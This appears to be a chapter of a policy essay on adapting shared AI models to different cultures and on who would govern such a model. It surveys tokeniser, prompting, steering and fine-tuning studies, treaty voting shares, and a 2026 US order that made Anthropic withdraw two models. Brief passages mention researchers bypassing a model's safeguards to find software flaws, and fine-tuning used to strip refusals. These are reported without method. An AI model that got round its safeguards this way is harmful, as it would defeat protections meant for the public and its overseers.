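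The way Unicode text is stored still affects AI. UTF-8, the most common way to store it, uses one byte for an English letter and three for an Amharic one. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports an experiment in which switching to an encoding that uses only two bytes for an Amharic letter cut the average Amharic sentence from 203 tokens to 138, while the average English sentence stayed at about 30.

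Developers can also repair a tokeniser after training. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) shows that adding up to 32,000 tokens to Meta's Llama 3 cut the Amharic token count from 7.59 times the English count to 0.98 times, without changing how the tokeniser handled English. Burmese fell only from 11.62 to 3.02 times, because a rule that splits text before the tokeniser processes it did not treat Burmese vowel signs as parts of words. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found that this rule breaks Burmese into 7.58 times as many pieces as a corrected one, but that the correction makes no difference to English, so developers who test mainly in English could easily miss the fault. With the extra tokens and the corrected rule together, Burmese fell to 1.21 times the English count.

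The model must then learn to use the new tokens, which normally requires further training and access to the weights. If a single developer kept the weights to itself, Burmese speakers could report the fault but would have to wait for the developer to fix it.

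## How well can a shared model be adapted to each culture?

A model's values may be harder to correct than its tokeniser. Step 4 of the objection is that a people could not adequately correct what a single developer's model does to its culture. This claim is partly technical. If nobody could adapt one model to many societies, even with full access to it, a vote on the developer's board would do little for Georgians or Slovenes.

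### What a well-adapted model would do

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets. The woman in Tbilisi who asks whether to move her father into a care home would get a different kind of answer under each.

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer, meaning one with some evidence behind it or one that a significant part of the population would accept. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. The woman would read the case for a care home and the case for keeping her father with her.
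- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified, such as Orthodox Christian ethics.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 per cent of Georgians would advise against the care home, so would 70 per cent of the model's replies.

All three approaches have drawbacks. To present the range of reasonable answers, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe views as much space as well-supported ones. To let users request a perspective, someone must decide which perspectives to allow. Matching a population's views is useful for simulating a survey, but it repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It can also produce inconsistent advice, since a woman who asked twice might get opposite answers simply because Georgians disagree.

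Researchers have mostly studied the last two targets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a target and whose views defined success. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country, though a school tutor arguably needs that coverage most.

The main methods of adaptation are listed here roughly from shallowest to deepest. The developer's rules would determine who could use the methods that require access to the model's weights.

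| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction before a conversation | API |
| Retrieval | The texts the model reads before it answers | API and a library of local texts |
| Steering | The model's internal state as it answers | Weights |
| Fine-tuning | Existing weights, or small added ones | Weights, or a service run by the developer |
| Community models | Nothing in the shared model, which small local models advise | API, sometimes with the probabilities of possible answers |
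| Separate post-training | Everything the model learns after base training | Weights of the base model |

### Telling a model where its user lives

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how far a prompt can shift the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country pairs: Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English in Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French in Canada; Hindi in India; Russian in Russia; and Chinese in China.

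Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was simply the question in the local language. The others added that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it how someone from there would answer. The researchers then calculated:

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer in English with no country named, R is its answer to the prompt under test, and H is the distribution of local people's survey answers. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 70 per cent of Jordanians answer yes to a question and 30 per cent answer no. A model that answers no is 0.7 away from them. If it switches to yes when the prompt mentions Jordan, the distance falls to 0.3, and the directional alignment is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A negative figure means the prompt moved the model's answer further from local people's answers.

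| Directional alignment | Language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

When the prompt did not mention a country, GPT-5.4's answers were on average 0.343 away from those of local people. Telling the model the user's country reduced this gap by 0.007, about 2 per cent, while asking it to predict a local's answer reduced it by 0.073, about 21 per cent. Mentioning the user's country changed many of the answers, but most of the change did not bring them closer to local opinion.

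These percentages understate what the prompts achieved, because the models gave one answer per question and one answer cannot match a divided population. In the Jordanian example, a distance of 0.3 remains even when the model picks the most popular answer. But this limit applies equally to every prompt, so it cannot explain why one prompt closed ten times as much of the gap as another.

Predictions improved most on religion and science, where GPT-5.4 gained 0.187, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. For three of the four models, the improvement was largest for Jordan. It was among the smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, partly because the models' default answers were already fairly close to opinion there. The models handled large, well-known contrasts better than subtle ones. For example, GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents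 express in their institutions, and it overstated the trust that Indian respondents express in theirs.

Models built for a single language did no better. When asked for predictions, the Arabic model Jais moved away from opinion in the three Arab countries (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved towards it (0.114). The Hindi model Airavata scored 0.031 for India, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. A Russian model from Yandex narrowly beat GPT-5.4 when both answered as Russians, but did much worse at predicting what Russians would answer. All three are far smaller than their competitors, and a country under MAGIC might only be able to train small models.

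### Knowing what people think and acting on it

GPT-5.4 can evidently predict Egyptian opinions that it does not draw on when an Egyptian asks it a question. This may be a sensible default, since a user who mentions her country has not asked the model to agree with her neighbours. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. Still, accurate prediction is poor evidence of adaptation, because a model can predict a culture's views without using them when it answers people from that culture.

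Other researchers have found similar gaps. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite a study in which models could describe a group's spread of opinion accurately but often failed to reproduce it when they answered as members of the group. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined models that make decisions for organisations. In one field, the models reached the right decision about equally often, even though some followed the organisation's way of deciding much more closely than others. A ministry that checked only a model's conclusions could therefore miss which values the model had used to reach them.

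Even people's own survey answers are a weak guide to what they want in a real situation. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each completed a standard values questionnaire and ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction on law and rights, but self-direction far above conformity on how to live their own lives.

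Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean cared mainly about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order. They might well disagree about whether to hold a company responsible for a true report that caused a panic. A model that had learned only their shared conclusion would have no basis for distinguishing their views in that case.

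A developer could have the model predict what people in the user's society would think, then take that into account in its reply. Someone would still have to decide when those views should count. Most users would want local opinion to affect advice on what to wear to a funeral, but fewer would want it to affect advice to a woman whose husband beats her, even where many people excuse such violence.

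### Better prompts and local texts

A ministry with only API access can at least improve the instruction it gives the model. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, automated the search for a good instruction. A language model generated many ways of telling a model to answer as a citizen of a given country. A program tried them on most of the countries and kept the wording that brought the answers closest to national averages on the ten-question map of values, and the researchers then tested that wording on the remaining countries. The table gives the mean distance between the model's answers and the national averages with no country named, with a simple handwritten prompt ("You are a citizen of", followed by the country), and with the most successful form of automatic search.

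| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten prompt cut the distance by 29 to 56 per cent and the optimised prompt by 39 to 71 per cent, though the optimised prompt did worse than the handwritten one for Llama 3.3. The gains varied widely between countries. With GPT-OSS 120B, the optimised prompt reduced the distance from Jordan by 4.29 units and from the United States by 0.14.

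These results look far better than those of Wedgwood and colleagues, mainly because the tests differ. The map reduces ten answers to two scores, so errors on separate questions can cancel out. It then compares those scores with a national average, which a single set of answers can match exactly. A third of Wedgwood and colleagues' questions concern government, democracy and trust, where models adapt badly, while the map has few such questions. The optimised prompts also had an advantage because the search for them used the same ten questions as the test. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map may not lead to appropriate behaviour in a long conversation.

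The ministry could also use retrieval, in which a program searches a library of selected local texts for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. An AI tutor in Slovenia would be less likely to describe Prešeren as a minor Romantic if its prompt included passages from Slovene critics. Retrieval works well for facts, laws and examples. It has less influence on judgement, because the model's existing tendencies still affect how it weighs the passages, and it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

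### Changing the model's internal state

Steering changes the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. Researchers show the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a workplace dispute with a religious outcome and the same dispute with a secular one. They average the differences between the resulting states and add a multiple of that average to the model's state as it answers new questions. This shifts the answers toward one side of the contrast without changing the model's weights.

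Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried this on three small open models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. Instead of survey questions, they used dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. On average, combining steering with a prompt that described the country brought the models closer to survey results than either method alone.

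But steering was imprecise. Pushing the models along one axis of the map of values also moved them along the other by 72 to 81 per cent as much. With a prompt added, the figure was still 53 to 74 per cent. Making a model more secular therefore also makes it value self-expression more, which is wrong for China, where people are unusually secular but value self-expression less than Western Europeans do. Dang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of value also tend to go together across countries, so the models may have learned a true pattern that some countries do not fit.

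Steering can also make a model less capable. Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8 to 53.0 per cent under the most disruptive combination of steering and prompting. The other two models lost between 1 and 3.4 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning on local answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a comparatively small set of examples. Researchers often do this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter takes little compute to train, and people can attach it for some users and remove it for others.

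Czolgowski and Iyasele used an adapter to correct Bielik, a Polish model. They first compared the model's answers about how important God is in a person's life with those of Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people, grouped by sex, age and education. They then trained the adapter on 1,180 examples of how the five American groups the model had portrayed least accurately answered non-religious questions. Training took under 14 minutes on a single chip, and the model's error on the question about God fell by 16.8 per cent for those groups.

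The model's error rose by 50.2 per cent for the Chinese groups. The adapter made the model's answers more religious for everyone, which helped with Americans and Slovaks but not with the mostly secular Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele also trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, on five Chinese groups. Qwen's error for those groups rose by 13.9 per cent, although with only five groups this may be chance. The experiment measured effects on only one survey question, so results on other topics might differ.

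The harm to the Chinese groups would matter only if everyone had to use the altered model. A developer could attach the American adapter only for Americans. Within a country, though, an adapter trained on the majority's answers might still move the model further from a minority's answers.

Training on several societies together may also prevent this kind of damage. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on judgements about values from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. One adapter trained on all three countries averaged 79.6 per cent accuracy, while separate adapters for each country averaged 77.0 per cent. The shared adapter had some extra Sinhala training questions, but it beat the separate one in Sinhala even without them. Examples from all three countries apparently allowed it to learn to tell them apart, which Bielik's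 adapter could not do. This is modest support for a common developer, because the test used a small model and multiple-choice questions.

### Small community models

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, left the shared model unchanged and surrounded it with small models, each trained on texts from one community. When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment. What happens next depends on the target:

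- To show a range of views, the shared model combines the comments into one reply.
- To follow a specified perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and answers on that basis.
- To match a population, it works out how likely each possible answer is after reading each comment separately, and a program averages the results according to each community's share of the population.

Feng and colleagues paired shared models with six community models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. This increased the shared models' coverage of the relevant values by an average of 68.5 per cent. The gains in following a perspective were smaller. ChatGPT's accuracy in answering survey questions as a member of a given American group rose from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's may need less help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement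 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives by itself.

For a country under a single developer, the practical advantages of community models matter more than these scores. The models are small enough to be lawful under both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, and their owners keep the weights. Te Hiku Media could train one on Māori texts without giving the texts to anyone, although the shared model would receive the Māori model's comments. The shared model would also write the final reply, so it could still weaken or misinterpret those comments.

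### Separate post-training

The deepest form of adaptation is to give each society its own post-training of a shared base model, with its own raters and specification. Georgians could then decide when the model gives an opinion, what it refuses to discuss and how it weighs a daughter's wishes against her duties. But they could not undo everything the base model had learned from texts written elsewhere.

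Silma, the Saudi adaptation of Google's Gemma, suggests that later training can change a model substantially. But it is a single case, and nobody outside the two companies knows exactly which stage of training produced the change.

Local raters alone may not be enough to adapt a model to a culture's values. Yao and colleagues examined an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which people had explained why they preferred one reply to another. People mentioned agreement with the reply's values in only 11.4 per cent of the explanations, and its helpfulness in 55.7 per cent. If Georgian raters simply chose the better of two answers, they might mostly teach the model to be clear and useful. Yao and colleagues instead had participants rank the values at stake and then write the answer they wanted. This method takes longer, but it shows a developer what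 to change.

On this evidence, the technical half of step 4 is probably false for a country that can obtain the weights and collect good data from its own people. It is more plausible for a country that can only write prompts, because prompts have large effects on a model's answers about religion and family but much weaker effects on its answers about trust and government.

### Does customisation produce stereotypes?

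A model told to answer as an Egyptian may produce a caricature of one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering models by broad labels can hide differences among the people who share a label. Yao and colleagues found evidence of this when they had models imitate members of the four Asian societies. The imitations varied less than real people did, and were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to participants' own values. They also matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people and, in Singapore, matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

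This is a serious fault if Taylor is right about misrecognition. A tutor that treated every Egyptian pupil as pious and obedient would present pupils with a foreign cliché of their own people. An uncustomised model could do less harm, because pupils might recognise it as an outsider.

The danger is greatest when a label is the model's only information. A developer could reduce it by training on what members of a society wrote and chose, letting users correct the model's assumptions, and not inferring a person's values from her language or name. National developers would have to take the same care, because regional models and models fine-tuned for particular cultures also failed to match real people in Yao and colleagues' tests.

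### Disagreement within a country

Even an accurate national average can mislead. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical country with two equally large groups, where 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second prefer option A. A model predicts the reverse. Its national figure of 50 per cent is correct, but its figure for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

Real differences within countries are large enough for this to matter. On one of Yao and colleagues' measures, the average difference between demographic groups within a society was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between societies. A model fitted to the average Korean could therefore suit an elderly Korean woman only slightly better than a model fitted to the average Japanese person.

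Developers can keep some of this disagreement in the training data. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke used Indonesian questions, each with votes from five citizens. Their model was 65.1 per cent accurate when trained only on the majority's choice and 68.9 per cent accurate when trained on all five votes. Developers can also check results separately for each group, but dividing survey respondents into narrow groups soon leaves too few people in some of them. Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped nine of their 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education because each had fewer than ten respondents.

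Patten objects to official versions of a culture, and a national profile built into a model is an official version. More data would not answer his objection. On contested questions, a model that sets out the main views people in the country hold is easier to defend than one that speaks for the average citizen, and it fits better with Kymlicka's concern for individual choice. But somebody must still decide which views to include, and Georgians may not want a foreign developer to make that decision.

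## Who would control the values of a shared model?

Georgians might accept a foreign developer's decisions more readily if they had a real say in them. Step 4 is partly political, because Georgians may lack the power to make engineers adapt a shared model to Georgia even when the engineers know how. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI is detailed enough to show who would have that power.

### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

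In the draft, a country's votes match its share of the project's equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained a model above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. They would divide half of this share equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

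Forethought requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including constraints on the model specification. With 67 per cent, the founders could narrowly pass such a constraint without the other countries, which together would hold at most 33 per cent. The other countries would have influence mainly when the founders disagreed, since losing one founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the vote would leave the remaining founders short of two thirds.

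Shares that companies buy carry no votes, which makes every remaining vote count for more.

| Who buys the open 23 per cent | United States | All nine founders | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 75.7% | 24.3% |
| Companies | 67.5% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

In the last case the United States has 52 of 77 voting shares and needs nobody's agreement. Governments could prevent this by buying shares themselves. But even if companies bought only half, the United States would need the support of other founders holding just 7 of their combined 15 points. The table also assumes that every country may vote with its part of the reserved 10 per cent. The draft mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, so countries outside the project may have no vote.

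The main text of Forethought's proposal, unlike the draft treaty, also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. Four of the nine could then block the United States. This would seriously limit American power but do little for anyone else, because the five English-speaking founders and the Netherlands would be enough to meet the requirement.

Many cultural choices might never go to a two-thirds vote. Only constraints on the specification count as major decisions, and MacAskill's example is a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. How a model advises a woman about her father's care looks more like a detail. The draft leaves all other decisions to a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Amending the treaty also takes two thirds, so the founders could remove a protection that had persuaded other countries to join.

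Small countries would have almost no influence. If 190 countries were in good standing, Slovenia's part of the reserved shares would be about 0.03 per cent of the total and India's about 0.9 per cent. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so 1 per cent would be 10 billion dollars, more than a tenth of Slovenia's annual GDP.

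A fairer voting rule would hardly help a small people such as the Slovenes. Slovenia would have about 0.03 per cent of the votes if every person in the world had one, and about 0.5 per cent if every country had one. MacAskill and Hadshar reject equal votes for countries because they would give around 100 small states at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. A small people can therefore control its own version of a model only if the treaty exempts some questions from the general vote.

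MacAskill admits that the group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. But he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, since the likely alternative is American domination. A purely American project would give other countries no votes.

### Would more members bring more moral diversity?

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue, in Forethought's note on AGI and world government, that admitting every country would add little moral diversity. Moving from rule by one person to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million. Moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. They hold this view weakly, and it concerns the very long term. They point out that most beings whose interests matter have not been born yet and would have no vote under either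 arrangement.

The count is roughly right, since the nine founding countries have about 760 million of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. But the number of people is a poor measure of the range of their values, because 760 million people from one country would be less diverse than 760 million from every continent.

A fairly small group can include most common views if its members are chosen at random from the whole world. If 5 per cent of the world's people hold a view, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100). Adding millions more people at random would add few widely held views. But the founders' citizens are not a random sample. Their countries belong to three of the eight cultural regions on Inglehart and Welzel's map, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

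Suppose that 5 per cent of people in the founding countries, and 60 per cent elsewhere, think a daughter should take in her ageing father, whatever sacrifices that requires. Widening the membership from the founding countries to the whole world would increase the population represented tenfold and raise support for this opinion from a fringe 5 per cent to a majority of about 55 per cent.

MacAskill and Hadshar could reply that the founding countries are themselves diverse. Yao and colleagues found nearly as much difference between groups within a society as between societies, and almost every outlook in the world has some supporters in the United States. But the American government would cast its 52 per cent of the votes as a block, and an opinion that 5 per cent of Americans share would seldom decide how it voted.

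Their next argument is also hard to reconcile with this one. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of a strong leader or the armed forces running their own country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. MacAskill and Hadshar infer from this that global membership might make authoritarian rule more likely. They may be right, but the gap also means that wider membership would considerably change whose values influenced the project's decisions. The stronger case for a narrow coalition is that some of the values it leaves out are dangerous, but the people who hold those values are unlikely to accept the founders as judges of that.

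### Safety against customisation

Votes would matter less if each country could alter its own copy of the model. But the draft treaty calls for "secure" models, which nobody can steal, even with a state's resources, or realistically make unsafe. Further training can change a model's manners or opinions, but it can also weaken its safeguards. A criminal group could use the same weights that let a ministry teach the model Georgian customs to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

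Countries outside the project could therefore buy only API access to the models it chose to offer. They could adapt these models with prompts, retrieval and input from small local models, but not with steering or independent post-training. Members would also receive profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, but the draft does not promise them the weights either. Under the main plan, each founder would keep an encrypted part of the weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use them.

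The developer could reduce this conflict by doing the retraining itself. Georgia would send its examples and its own specification, and the developer would train a Georgian version, test its safeguards and run it without releasing the weights. Georgia could have nearly everything that separate post-training offers, but it would have to hand over its data, something Te Hiku Media refused to do, and wait its turn behind other countries.

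The developer could also publish the weights of models too weak to be dangerous. Georgians could alter these as they liked, but perhaps few people would use a Georgian model years behind the one available everywhere else.

Under either arrangement, someone must decide what counts as safety. Refusing to help build a biological weapon is a safety rule in any country, but refusing to mock a prophet or to discuss suicide may be a matter of safety in one country and of manners or religion in another. If the developer alone defines safety, it can stop a country from deciding almost any question by calling it a safety question.

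### What each country could decide

A reasonable division would leave a choice to each country unless a bad choice there could seriously harm people elsewhere. The developer would also have to keep decisions about the base model, because every version starts from it.

| Choice | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Forms of address, humour, school examples | Each country |
| Default advice on family, faith and death | Each country, with freedom for users to ask for something else |
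| Disputed history and borders | Each country for emphasis; the developer for facts |
| Training data and tokeniser | The developer, with a guaranteed minimum for each language |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | The developer |
| Withdrawal of a model | The developer, under conditions fixed by treaty |

OpenAI already divides choices in a similar way for foreign governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out OpenAI's policy, allows a local version of ChatGPT to change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. No version may assist persecution or mass surveillance. When the policy appeared in February, OpenAI was testing a version for Estonian students that followed local curricula and teaching methods.

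OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's rules by who may override them. Local versions of ChatGPT may depart only from the lowest-ranked rules, called guidelines, unless a law requires more. OpenAI encourages but does not require other companies and public bodies that build on its API to respect this limit. A ministry that builds its own tutor on OpenAI's models therefore has more freedom than one that adopts ChatGPT.

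Such a policy becomes difficult in border disputes. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Korea's government denies any dispute exists, and that the answer prompted Korean efforts to build national models. Under OpenAI's present rules, a Korean ChatGPT could word the answer more tactfully but could not leave out Japan's claim in order to please the government.

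If Korean law required the omission, ChatGPT would have to tell users what kind of information was missing and why. A government can therefore get an omission by passing a law, even if it could not get one as OpenAI's partner. The draft treaty has no comparable rule about local law. Japan and South Korea would both be founders of Intelsat for AGI, so its board might have to settle the question by a vote.

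### Asking the public

Some companies consult the public about their specifications. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

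That average could conceal large differences between countries. For example, it would be the same if Americans agreed 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 75 per cent. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, subjects on which societies also disagree with one another.

After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says it is less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that a local version cannot override. OpenAI also raises the possibility of several sets of defaults for different value systems, which would suit a shared model much better than one set based on an average. To create these sets, a developer would need to know people's reasons as well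 as their preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of collecting explicit criteria along with people's rankings, so that others can see why a crowd preferred an answer.

Developers can also use public input directly in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two models, one trained on principles gathered from a representative sample of American adults and the other on the standard constitution of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A single developer serving the whole world could do the same with a sample from each country, although it would still have to decide what to do when the samples disagreed.

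Anthropic has since held talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It hopes the talks might inform Claude's constitution, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. After one conversation about mentors, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude then misbehaved less on several of the company's tests. The participants contributed to the idea, but Anthropic chose the tests and decides whether to use the result.

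None of these consultations gives anyone outside the company a vote. An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) notes that Claude's new constitution does not use the term "human rights", whereas the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The new text still covers some of the same rights, including privacy, equal treatment and political freedom, but the comment finds no clear provision for others, such as freedom of religion. Such a change affects users in every country where Anthropic offers Claude, and no government has to approve it.

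### Local access and foreign control

Governments that want more control can buy products that companies advertise as "sovereign". In a Stanford University report, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and found that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers. A government may gain real control over where its data is stored, who operates the computers and which country's courts can demand access. But storing Slovene pupils' homework in Ljubljana, for example, does not change what an AI tutor tells them about the poet Prešeren.

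Nvidia and OpenAI offer customers different kinds of control. Nvidia supplies chips, software and models with published weights, so a customer can retrain a model but may find it expensive to switch to another maker's chips. OpenAI sells access to its models, and none of its sovereignty offers lets a government inspect or modify the underlying system. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives by June 2026, six of them solely about education.

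Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, warn that a supplier of this kind can update the software remotely or turn it off when a government displeases it. They compare such deals to nineteenth-century schemes in which European companies built railways and ports in places their home governments wanted to control. The comparison is one-sided, because a government today can often change supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to preserve this choice, for instance by using open-weight models. Under a single developer, a government could not follow that advice for the most advanced models.

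### Nineteen days in June

A government can quickly end access to a shared model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

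Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. It then trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases.

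On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported.

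The dispute was about security, and the order did not require Anthropic to change the model's cultural values. The dispute is relevant here because foreign governments had no formal part in deciding whether to withdraw or restore the models. Their schools and ministries could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, but if there were only one developer, they would have no other advanced model to switch to. A country that had spent years fitting a model to its schools might also lose much of that work if that model were withdrawn, since an adapter trained for one set of weights does not normally work with another.

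The case for a single developer depends on some power to withdraw a model, because a dangerous fault may appear only after release. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a transparent and fair legal procedure. The draft treaty would require two thirds of the votes to decide when to deploy a model. Its list of major decisions does not mention withdrawal, so on a literal reading the United States could withdraw a model with its own 52 per cent of the votes.

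Forethought would give the leaders of all founding countries access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The switches would help to prevent the United States from seizing the project, but they could only stop the service, not change the model's values. They would also create another way for a Slovenian school that relied on the model to lose access to it.

### Protection that does not depend on votes

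A treaty could protect small countries better by limiting what the majority may decide. It could list the cultural choices that belong to each country and forbid the board from changing the list for any country without that country's consent. It could also require the developer to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency. An independent panel could decide whether a refusal to customise was really about safety. Margalit and Raz would have preferred an impartial tribunal to national judgement if anyone could enforce its rulings. The developer would be unusually easy to bind because its founders could write the panel's authority into its contracts.

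The nearest provision in the draft is a promise to countries in good standing not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. It does not mention culture, and the founders could use their 67 per cent to decide that a country had lost its good standing.

A country would be safest from a sudden withdrawal if it could run its own copy of the model. Meinhardt and colleagues describe "air-gapped" data centres, cut off from the supplier's network, where security-cleared local staff run the systems, mostly for defence and intelligence agencies. A similar centre in Ljubljana could keep a Slovene tutor working after the developer withdrew it elsewhere. But it would also add another place from which the weights could be stolen, and the developer could not easily correct a dangerous fault in a copy it could no longer reach.

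## Do several developers produce several sets of values?

People who object to a single developer usually want more countries to build their own models. This would protect cultures only if different developers' models expressed different values, and if a country's own model suited its people better than a foreign one. Buyl and colleagues measured regional differences that suggest developers can produce models with different values, and Negru and colleagues reached the same conclusion about American and Chinese models. But the companies in those tests mostly come from large or rich countries. Slovenia would start later, with much less money and training text. It can learn more from sovereign models, which states or regions present as national alternatives to foreign ones.

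### Indian models and Indian values

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models made for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra) with six global models (GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Aya, Gemma and two versions of Llama). Two of the four tasks concerned values. In one, the models answered the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map, and in the other, they answered 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The other two concerned everyday practices. The models answered factual questions about Indian and American customs, and judged whether someone in a short scene had behaved acceptably.

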